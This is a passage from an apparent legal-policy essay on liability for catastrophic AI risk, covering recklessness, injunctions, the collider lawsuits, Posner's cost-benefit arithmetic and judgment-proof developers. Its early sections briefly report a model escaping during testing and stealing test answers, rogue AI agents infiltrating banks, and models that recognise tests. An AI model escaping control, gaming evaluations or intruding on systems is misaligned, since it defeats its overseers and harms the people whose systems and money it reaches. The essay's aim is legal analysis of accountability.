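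To convict the chief executive herself, prosecutors would have to prove what she personally knew and that she took part in the decision. Her memo would prove both. Without it, the safety researcher might be the only person who knew enough, and he might have had no power to stop the training.

### Does training a model endanger anyone yet?

An AI developer could argue that training a model endangers nobody, because the danger arises only if someone later decides to release it, and the company may decide not to. Similarly, a landlord who buys a faulty boiler endangers nobody until he lets the flat. The developer's argument is good if the model stays on secure computers and can do nothing until somebody runs it.

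The argument that training is mere preparation is weaker if the model can act during training or testing. The Hugging Face attack occurred during testing, before OpenAI had decided whether to release the models to the public. A developer that knows its models sometimes escape, and starts another run with the same safeguards, can't easily make that argument. But a court would still have to connect the run to a danger of death, and a model that escapes and steals the answers to a test has not put anyone's life at risk, even if later models might.

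### The investigations in Florida and Arizona

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI is separate from its civil suit. According to Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026), prosecutors opened it in April 2026 after reading the ChatGPT conversations of Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. He had asked about ammunition and when the student union would be busiest. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The state demanded OpenAI's internal policies on threats of harm and records of how it cooperates with the police. Hindustan Times reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

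Prosecutors later expanded the investigation to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, according to Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT how to dispose of a body. In September Uthmeier promised another round of subpoenas. The investigation was still ongoing, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged the company since.

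The investigation has little to do with recklessness toward humanity. Prosecutors said they would consider a Florida rule that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. The helper must normally intend the crime, which is much harder to prove than recklessness, and no one at OpenAI is known to have read Ikner's messages before the shooting. Florida's nearest equivalent to reckless endangerment is exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence, which carries at most 60 days in jail.

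Arizona's investigation is closer to a loss-of-control case. Attorney General Kris Mayes said in late 2026 that her office was investigating OpenAI and other companies, which she did not name, over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that an investigation need not lead to charges. The case could help establish when a developer is criminally responsible for something its model did without being asked. It is unlikely to test Arizona's endangerment law, which requires a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, because an intruder in a bank's computers usually threatens only money and data.

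### An international crime of postericide

McKinnon, a political theorist, argues for a crime designed for dangers of this size. She calls it postericide and defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity." It has two elements:

- The conduct must create or worsen an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued.
- The person must act intentionally or recklessly.

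Nobody has to die for the crime to be complete. In one of McKinnon's examples, a company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The company collapses, the spraying stops, and temperatures rise sharply because the world has kept burning fossil fuels. She uses the example to show how such a danger could arise, without deciding who would be guilty.

She compares the crime to drunk driving. A prosecutor only has to show that the driver had more alcohol in his blood than the law allows, not that he was about to hit someone. Legislators can set that limit because they know how often drivers kill people after drinking various amounts. Nobody has comparable figures for AI and extinction, so a court or legislature would have to decide from theory which training runs count as dangerous.

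McKinnon's account of recklessness also differs from the Model Penal Code's in a way that could help AI developers. She describes reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. The chief executive in the made-up case knows about the danger but thinks the benefits and the race justify it. A jury applying the Code could reject the executive's opinion and convict her, but under McKinnon's description, read literally, she would have a defence as long as her opinion was sincere.

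McKinnon bases her case on human security, meaning people's reliable protection from threats to life and to the basic goods they need. She does not base it on the loss of future generations' art, knowledge or happiness, because she doubts that international criminal law is meant to protect such things. The philosopher Larry May thinks an international crime must usually target people for belonging to some smaller group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. Extinction threatens everyone alike, so postericide would fail his test. McKinnon rejects the test and argues that widespread violations of basic rights should be enough. She seems right, since it would be odd if a crime became less international because it threatened everyone.

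The practical objections are more serious. She acknowledges that existing international crimes require intention, that none punishes endangerment as such, and that international courts try individuals rather than companies. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* similarly argues that, without wider changes to the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a proposed crime of destroying the environment would not reach the companies mainly responsible. The United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based, have not joined the court.

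McKinnon also worries that the people creating the danger might go to great lengths to hide it, which could make extinction more likely. For AI, this could begin with lawyers telling executives to stop estimating the risk. The public would then lose some of its best evidence about what developers believe, and safety staff would find it harder to get written warnings to the board.

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues for a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Requiring intent avoids the argument about recklessness, but the crime would cover far fewer people. It could apply to someone who used an AI model to design a plague, but not to a company that hoped its model would be safe.

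### Offences that don't require recklessness

Uthmeier wants Florida to create a new offence that, as CBS News described it, would make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. Taken literally, that is strict liability. But Uthmeier also said he wanted to know how much executives knew about what their chatbots did, and nobody had yet drafted the bill, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027. The offence would require a chatbot to have contributed to a crime, so it would not apply to a dangerous training run that had harmed nobody.

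American law has some crimes that executives can commit without knowing it. John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, was convicted and fined $250 after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore food warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

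A legislature could apply the same idea to AI by making it a crime to train a model above a stated size without a licence and holding the chief executive responsible. A prosecutor would then have to prove the size of the run and the missing licence, but not the probability of extinction. The penalty would be hard to set, because a small fine would not deter a frontier developer, while a long prison sentence for an honest mistake about the size of a run would be unjust. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to read serious crimes as requiring no guilty state of mind. A statute could reasonably impose large fines on companies without proof of fault and reserve prison for people who knew they had no licence.

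### What could deter someone who would die too?

The chief executive in the made-up case already accepts a 5% chance of dying along with everyone she knows. The threat of prison after extinction would not deter her further, because no one would be left to impose the sentence. Her willingness to share the danger might persuade a jury that she was sincere, but it doesn't excuse her, just as risking his own life doesn't excuse a drunk driver.

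The drunk driver example also suggests how punishment could still work. He may ignore a small chance of killing himself but still worry about losing his licence, because the police are much more likely to stop him than he is to crash. Similarly, a penalty for starting a dangerous run would apply in the 95% of outcomes in which the chief executive survives, which are the outcomes that tempted her to take the risk. The Model Penal Code's maximum of a year in prison may be too short to matter to her. Its alternative fine of twice the gain could matter a great deal to the company, since a run that made $2 billion in profit could lead to a $4 billion fine.

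Some people might go ahead despite the threat of prosecution, because they believe that AI will save humanity or that a competitor would be far more dangerous. The threat might work better on the directors, engineers and data centre owners they depend on. These people have less to gain from a successful run, and many of them could refuse to take part. Uthmeier's list of penalties also includes a court-ordered monitor and a suspension of business, either of which could stop an executive who still wanted to proceed.

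## Can a court stop an activity before it destroys everyone?

In a civil case, a judge can order a company to stop a dangerous activity without finding anyone guilty of a crime. The judge can grant this order, called an injunction, even if a disaster would leave no one alive to sue or the company could not pay damages. If the company disobeys, the judge can fine it or jail its managers for contempt of court.

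### What the plaintiff has to show

An injunction is a remedy rather than a claim, so the plaintiff must identify a legal wrong that the defendant is about to commit, such as negligence or a public nuisance. In a federal court she also needs standing, a personal stake in the case. She must show that she faces a concrete injury, that the defendant's conduct would cause it, and that a ruling in her favour would probably prevent it. The US Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". State courts set their own rules on standing, and many are less strict.

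An AI training run might finish before a trial began, so the plaintiff would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial is over. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the plaintiff must show that she is likely to win at trial, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest.

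Extinction is irreparable on any definition, but under *Winter* a plaintiff must also show that the harm is likely. The lower courts in that case had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough, and the Supreme Court said that was too lenient. Even if a plaintiff proved that a training run had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the harm would be unlikely in the ordinary sense of the word. When the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour, some appeals courts only require her to raise serious questions about the merits, but they still expect irreparable harm to be likely. She could argue that exposure to the risk is itself the harm, but many courts reject that argument even from people who have breathed asbestos.

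A plaintiff may also be unable to afford a preliminary injunction. Federal rules normally require whoever wins one to put up security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges have often set a token sum in environmental cases, but they don't have to, and few private plaintiffs could cover a frontier developer's losses from even a month's delay.

### Can a judge forbid a mere risk?

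American judges rarely issue injunctions against negligence as such, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law review article about the lawsuits against a particle collider. One reason is that a careless driver may drive all day without hitting anyone, so a judge who stopped him would never learn whether he would have injured somebody. Another is that someone else usually deals with the danger first. If a neighbour gets drunk and fires guns in his front yard while children play nearby, their parents call the police. This second reason has less force for frontier AI, because there are few rules for anyone to enforce.

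Johnson's best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A coal company in the mountains of eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine. The railway feared that the ground would sink and send a landslide onto its branch line. Equal numbers of experts testified for each side. The trial judge thought that some slipping was probable, but that a slide would hit a passing train only by an unlikely coincidence, and he refused to stop the mining. The appeals court reversed his decision. It accepted that the odds were against a disaster but wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". (Equity is the body of law from which injunctions come.)

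Taken literally, that sentence would require closing the railway as well as the mine, since trains also kill people at a known rate. The case is also easier than one about extinction, because everyone understood how undermining a slope could cause a landslide, and the main uncertainty was whether a train would be passing. In a suit against an AI developer, the experts would disagree about whether the disaster could happen at all.

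A New York case from 1892, *Brennan v. Gellick*, shows how reluctant judges can be to stop an activity even after it has caused some harm. Blasting had damaged the plaintiff's property, but the court would not stop it without better evidence that he faced irreparable injury. It invited him to apply again if he found some. Waiting for more evidence is sensible when the risk is further property damage, but it would not work if the only sufficient evidence were a catastrophe that killed everyone.

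### A danger that everyone shares

Courts have sometimes allowed groups to sue over very small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person about a one in 200,000 lifetime chance of developing skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule.

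The Supreme Court made this kind of argument harder in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), when it refused to let environmental groups rely on the statistical likelihood that logging would affect some of their members. A 2011 paper by the law professor Bradford Mank, also titled *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, examines what the ruling means for the methyl bromide decision. He had earlier argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

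The methyl bromide reasoning would do little to help a plaintiff worried about extinction, even if courts still accept it. Extinction would either kill everyone or not happen, so recruiting more members would not raise the chance that at least one of a group's members is harmed.

A plaintiff should not lose standing merely because everyone shares the danger. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a case about voters' access to information, the Supreme Court said that a concrete injury can support standing even if it is widely shared, and gave a mass tort as an example. On this point federal standing law is less strict than the special-injury rule in public nuisance, which would exclude nearly all private plaintiffs.

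### The collider suit in Hawaii

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine in a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. The court's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) records three ways they said the collider might destroy the Earth. A runaway reaction could turn the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. A microscopic black hole could swallow it. Or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, could set off another runaway reaction.

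The collider belongs to CERN, a research organisation that 20 European states then governed. According to the blog Conflict of Laws, one of the plaintiffs told The New York Times that he was concentrating on the American defendants and did not know whether CERN would appear in court. The plaintiffs argued that the American government should have prepared an environmental impact statement because it had contributed $531 million to the collider. US law requires such a statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

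Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008, concluding that there was no major federal action and that she had no jurisdiction. The United States had contributed less than 10% of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, and courts had found similar shares too small in earlier cases. It was also only a non-voting observer at CERN. Gillmor did not rule on whether the collider was dangerous, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". Johnson notes that even a victory would have achieved little, because the statute would only have required a pause while officials wrote the environmental statement.

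The government had also disputed Sancho's standing to sue. According to Ashley Tan, writing on the website of a Michigan technology law journal, the government argued that his injury was not personal to him because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. Under that argument, Sancho could have sued if the collider had threatened only him.

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit rejected the suit without adopting that argument. Its three-page ruling, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), has no force as precedent. The judges held that Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and that a speculative fear is not an injury. They added that an order would not have affected the collider, because the US government did not control it and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) had similarly argued,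 in a brief for several nuclear physicists, including two Nobel laureates, that CERN would carry on even if the United States withdrew its money.

The judges did not explain how they knew the fear was speculative. They may well have been right, but their ruling gives almost no guidance on how much evidence would make such a fear credible. Courts elsewhere avoided the science too. Physics World reported that a Swiss court dismissed a suit because treaties protect CERN from legal process. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the launch in 2008 but left open a complaint that the experiment violated the right to life, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

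### What Germany's constitutional court required

The most useful ruling came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG 2010). A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, said that in the worst case its collider would destroy the planet in less than five years. Relying on her constitutional right to life, she wanted the German government, as a member of CERN, to press for the collider to run at no higher energy than older machines until experiments had disproved the danger.

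The judges declined to hear her complaint, but they held that the greater the danger to life, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. If a scientific project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, that harm must be practically ruled out under the current state of science and technology. A government must take precautions if there is an intelligible way for such harm to come about, and if scientists are discussing that possibility or cannot completely rule it out. If the government is itself taking part in the activity, it must then stop.

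*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that a German woman lost her court case because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. The judges distinguished reasonable doubts from purely hypothetical chains of events, which everybody in a technological society has to live with. A person who wants the state to act on a warning must respond to the arguments against it, rather than simply demand that the state refute her. Some of the woman's ideas, including one about an "atto-quasar", had never been published or worked out even in outline. The size of the feared disaster did not excuse this, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a large enough catastrophe.

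The judges contrasted her case with two earlier ones about nuclear power. Nobody in those cases denied that radioactivity could kill, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. The judges also gave the government considerable latitude, saying that it must consider all tenable scientific views but that a court will not settle a scientific controversy.

A court in North Rhine-Westphalia later went further and held that, given current science, the collider could not be hazardous, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. The machine has run for years without destroying anything. But Johnson pointed out in 2009 that years of safe operation would not strictly prove the critics wrong, since in some theories a black hole would grow slowly at first.

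### Judging the scientists when you can't judge the science

Johnson asked what a judge should do if a collider case got past these obstacles. The hardships would be easy to compare, since an injunction would idle thousands of people and delay important discoveries, while wrongly refusing one would end the world. Deciding whether the plaintiffs had raised a serious question would be harder, because almost no one outside particle physics can check the calculations.

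Expert witnesses would help less than usual. Most people qualified to testify would fear for either their careers or their lives. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges screen scientific evidence partly by asking whether the theory can be tested and whether other scientists accept it. The critics' theory could be confirmed only by the destruction of the planet, and the scientists whose acceptance would count belonged to the community whose judgement the plaintiffs were challenging.

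Johnson argues that judges can examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim, since courts routinely assess human behaviour. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that had damaged the shuttle. Johnson suggests that judges look for four kinds of failure, any one of which could justify an injunction if the evidence were strong enough. The last column applies them to an AI developer.

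| Possible failure | In the collider case | In a case about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Defective theory | Physicists kept revising their theory of small black holes | Researchers have no settled theory of how to control very capable models |
| Faulty work | A mistake in the calculations, data or software | Tests that miss dangerous behaviour, or that the model can recognise as tests |
| Credulity and neglect | Groupthink among people working on the same project | Managers who dismiss a warning because earlier models did little harm |
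| Bias and influence | Physicists whose careers depended on the machine | Executives and researchers who own shares in the company |

His strongest evidence is how the theoretical case for safety changed. In 1999 the argument was that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new collider might make one if space had extra dimensions. In 2003 physicists argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned whether it would. By 2008 CERN was relying on a third argument, that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed certain white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

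This history shows that a judge should not have relied on the first two assurances. It is weaker evidence against the third, which rests on observations of stars and does not depend on black holes evaporating. People who replace a weak argument with a better one may simply be doing their job. Johnson's method also can't produce a probability. Almost every large project involves ambitious people and past mistakes, so a judge who looked only for those could stop nearly any of them. Johnson recognised the danger that frivolous objectors could halt any experiment too complicated for outsiders to understand, and he took no position on whether the collider should be stopped.

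Still, if courts refused to look at the evidence, scientists would be the only judges of their own experiments. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, again argued that courts "can and must evaluate these risks", and warned that how people frame questions about risk can shield an experiment from challenge. In a thesis, Arvidsson (2023) considers Johnson's method under English law, where a judge deciding on a temporary injunction asks whether there is a serious question to be tried, whether damages would be adequate and where the balance of convenience lies. This test favors the plaintiff more than the *Winter* test does, because she doesn't have to show that disaster is likely.

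### Posner puts a price on extinction

Richard Posner, the judge in the rail-car case, tried to calculate whether such a risk was worth taking. His book *Catastrophe* (2004) considers an older collider on Long Island, whose critics feared strangelets. He was asking what Congress or a regulator should do, but a judge weighing hardships could use the same sum, which Johnson sets out as an equation:

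*net benefit = research benefits − costs − (probability of extinction × cost of extinction)*

Posner guessed that the research would be worth $2.1 billion over ten years, against costs of $1.7 billion. He put the chance of extinction at one in ten million a year, or one in a million over the ten years. To price extinction, he valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result to allow for future generations. This came to $600 trillion, or $500 trillion in present value. The expected loss was therefore $500 million, and the sum was:

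*$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.1 billion*

On these figures the collider was not worth running, although Posner thought he had been generous about its benefits.

Johnson shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. When he raises the research benefits to $3 billion and lowers the value of a life to $35,000, the loss of $100 million becomes a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations, but restoring it still gives a gain of about $950 million. Most of the change comes from the research benefits, and Posner admitted he had plucked his own estimate of those out of the air.

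The value assigned to a life matters even more. Economists who study the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs value a life at about $5 million. Posner used a hundredth of that, because he thought people would want much less money to accept a tiny risk. Johnson objects that a person who dies from an unlikely accident is just as dead as one who dies from a likely one. At $5 million a life, extinction would cost $30 quadrillion before counting anyone not yet born, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would cost $30 billion.

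Johnson counts future people by multiplying $129,000 for each year of life by six billion people and the five billion years left before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. This gives about $3.9 septillion, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ dollars. The expected loss would then exceed the collider's $400 million net benefit if the chance of extinction were greater than about one in ten quadrillion. No scientist could show that the risk was below that level. If the value of humanity is infinite, any probability of extinction above zero is enough to forbid the experiment.

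The same reasoning can also count against an injunction. Stephen Hawking said the Large Hadron Collider was vital if humanity was not to "stultify and eventually die out". If there is even a minute chance that he was right, a judge who stops the machine also risks extinction, and the arithmetic can't establish which chance is larger. For this reason, the German court's approach is better. The court requires an intelligible account of the danger before it gives weight to the size of the disaster.

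Posner's method is more useful when the probability is not tiny. A 5% chance of losing $600 trillion is an expected loss of $30 trillion, and lowering the assumed value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 would hardly make the project worthwhile. The argument would then be about whether 5% was the right figure.

### How an AI case would differ

A plaintiff who sued an AI developer in its home state could avoid several of the mistakes that defeated the Hawaii suit. The developer would control the model, would have no treaty protecting it, and would have to obey the court's order.

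She would also find it easier to show that her fear was credible. CERN's safety report said there was no basis for any concern about the collider, whereas the heads of three leading AI developers signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Aguirre overstates the agreement in writing that there "isn't even controversy about the risk among those building it", since Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long dismissed the danger. But a judge could hardly reject her fear as outsiders' speculation when the heads of leading developers have expressed it too.

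Under the German test, frontier AI falls somewhere between the collider and a nuclear power station. Nobody disputes that radioactivity kills. Experts seriously discuss how people might lose control of a model, but they disagree about whether that could lead to extinction. A claimant would need to describe the steps from a particular model to the disaster and answer the main objections to each.

Timing would be harder to prove for AI than for CERN's collider, which had a planned start date. AI developers train one model after another, each somewhat more capable, and nobody can say which will be the first that could kill everyone. Before every training run, including the one that produces a model that kills everyone, a judge could reasonably find that the danger was not yet imminent.

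The plaintiff's biggest new problem would be that other developers could carry on. A federal injunction binds only the defendant, its staff and people who knowingly help it to disobey, so an order against OpenAI would not stop Google, let alone a company in China. The plaintiff might still have standing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases from new American cars, even though most emissions came from elsewhere, because a partial reduction in the risk was enough.

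The balance of hardships could be different for an AI developer than it was for CERN. No rival of CERN was about to switch on a similar machine with fewer precautions. An AI developer could say that stopping it would hand the lead to someone less careful, so both sides would claim to be preventing extinction. Posner's calculation would then depend on how much the injunction changed the total risk. At his valuation of extinction, an order that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would be worth $600 billion, and one that raised it to 5.1% would do $600 billion of damage. A judge would have to decide which was more likely, and she could not settle that from Johnson's questions about the developer or from the developer's admissions.

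### Suing the state for failing to regulate

A government can regulate every developer in its territory, so a plaintiff might sue the government instead. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a state should not postpone action against a serious and irreversible danger just because the science is uncertain. They consider this a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI even though nobody knows the probability of extinction.

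States and lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds everyone or only guides those who have adopted it. The principle is also vague about how strict the rules should be, so a government that required developers to publish safety plans could claim to have taken precautions.

Climate cases show that such suits can succeed in Europe. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life to order the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the problem, but the court replied that every country must do its share. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. It allowed an association of older women to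 bring the case but rejected the claims of four individual members, because it did not want to let everyone affected by climate change sue. An organisation might therefore do better than an individual in a case about AI.

Both courts could rely on decades of measurements and on targets that governments had largely accepted. AI has no agreed equivalent of a 25% cut, so a judge would have to invent a standard or tell the government to produce one. A European government also has little power over training runs in California or China, although it can restrict the sale of the resulting models.

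The suit would be most valuable in the United States but least likely to succeed there. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from private violence. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was injuring some of the 21 young people who had sued, but held that judges could not order the government to adopt a plan to phase out fossil fuels. In an earlier American case about the end of the world, Wagner and Sancho relied partly on a European document called the Precautionary Principle, but Judge Gillmor dismissed that part of their claim because the document had never become part of US law.

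A group of states could instead take the question to the International Court of Justice through the UN General Assembly, as Vanuatu and its allies did for climate change. In July 2025 the court advised that a state may break international law by failing to exercise due diligence in regulating private companies' emissions. A similar opinion on AI would not bind the United States or China, but it could help plaintiffs in countries whose judges consider international law when interpreting a constitutional right to life.

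## What does liability deter when the damage exceeds everything the defendant owns?

If no court stops a dangerous activity beforehand, the law has to rely on the threat of damages afterwards to deter companies, and a company can lose only what it owns.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that the term applies to firms whose assets and insurance are smaller than the harm they cause, as well as to penniless drivers. Under strict liability, such a firm pays the same amount for any loss above its assets, so it spends too little on preventing the largest losses.

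Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would destroy $1 trillion of property and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

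### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion disaster

Ramakrishnan's second example concerns how much a company will spend to make a disaster less likely. The company has $5 billion, and the disaster would cause $200 billion of harm. Without precautions, the chance of disaster is 2%. The company can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety programme. The last two columns of the table add the cost of each programme to the expected loss. The company's own loss is never more than $5 billion.

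| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the company under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The company does best with the basic programme, although society would do best with the comprehensive one. Liability makes the basic programme worth buying, but upgrading to the advanced one costs the company $40 million and reduces its own expected loss by only $25 million, even though it spares other people $1 billion.

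With the same figures, the company would prefer the advanced programme if it owned more than $8 billion and the comprehensive one if it owned more than $37.5 billion, so it would not need $200 billion to make the right choice. The gap between assets and harm therefore matters less than whether the company has enough to lose to justify the next precaution.

### Does negligence do better?

Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence. Under strict liability, a disaster bankrupts the company however careful it was, whereas under negligence the company might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care and owe nothing. He argues that the chance of avoiding liability gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive programmes, depending on how closely the court's standard follows the reduction in risk.

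He is right about the advanced programme if the defence is reliable. Suppose juries always excuse a company that runs it and never excuse one that runs only the basic programme. The advanced programme then costs the company $50 million in total and the basic one $60 million, so it chooses the advanced one. It would still do so if the defence sometimes failed, as long as it succeeded more than 60% of the time. But if juries excused the basic programme more than one time in five, the company would choose that instead.

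The comprehensive programme, however, costs $200 million. The company's expected loss is only $100 million even if it does nothing, so no legal defence could be worth $200 million to it. On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence liability cannot make a company that cares only about money adopt the safest programme.

A court that applied the negligence standard correctly could lead the company to take less care. The comprehensive programme costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so a court weighing costs against benefits should require it. The advanced programme would then not protect the company from liability, and the company would return to the basic one. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if the court requires less care than the cost-benefit test does.

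Economists have found that negligence can often deter defendants with somewhat less money than strict liability can, and Ramakrishnan cites Shavell's paper for this point. In the example, a company would need about $30 billion in assets to find the comprehensive programme worthwhile if courts required it, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. A company with $5 billion would not find it worthwhile under either rule.

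*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, another theoretical paper, finds that the advantage can be reversed. In its model, negligence produces more care when care requires something other than money, such as effort, and strict liability produces more when care requires money. When a company close to bankruptcy spends money on safety, some of that money would otherwise go to its victims, so safety is cheaper for the company. This discount is tiny when disaster is unlikely. At a 0.5% risk, it would take only $250,000 off the advanced programme's $50 million cost.

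Ramakrishnan also makes a more practical argument, about how companies make decisions. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its managers that following or exceeding best practice may save the company from ruin. She can't tell them this under strict liability, so managers and programmers who may be less cautious have more influence. This argument may be stronger than the arithmetic because it doesn't depend on the company calculating its odds precisely. But best practice can fall well short of the comprehensive programme, particularly if every developer has the same reason to avoid paying for that programme.

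### Which developers could pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether frontier developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he estimates is the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive it, because each had net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were less secure because they were losing money and their main assets were software and skilled staff. They would have had to raise the money from investors, who might have preferred to withdraw.

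Investors have since valued both companies much more highly. But a high share price protects victims poorly, because it could collapse after the disaster. A rich company can also put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little. In a 1990 study, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins concluded that fear of liability had greatly increased the number of small companies in hazardous American industries.

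Trout worries less about the industry's lack of assets than about the race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that costs one company money and benefits its rivals. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

He may be right about a $20 billion disaster. But a million deaths, at $10 million each, would come to $10 trillion, which is more than even Alphabet could pay.

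### Making companies insure

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Ramakrishnan's imaginary company ran the basic programme, an insurer covering the full $200 billion disaster would face a 1% chance of paying out, so it would have to charge at least $2 billion. The company would be paying that $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

A legislature could change the company's incentives by requiring it to insure against the full damage. An insurer that could see which safety programme the company ran might charge $2 billion with the basic programme, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The company would then choose the comprehensive programme, because its premium plus its safety spending would equal the cost to society in the table.

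*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve companies' incentives to take care if insurers can observe how careful they are. If insurers can't, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and insurance weakens the incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance may also keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

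Trout cites evidence that such requirements can work. In a 2019 study, the economist Judson Boomhower examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers provide financial security against environmental costs. About 6% of producers left the market, many of them small companies with poor environmental records, and pollution fell.

Insurance also depends on liability to discourage risk-taking. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Liability and Insurance Comments* to a group advising California on frontier AI. If a statute protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer's insurer expects to pay less and can lower the premium, even though the model is just as dangerous.

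### How nuclear power companies share the cost

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private investors were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could ruin them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the Act encouraged them by capping each operator's liability. In return, American operators must provide several layers of funding for victims.

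| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million for each reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more for each reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to provide further relief | No fixed amount |

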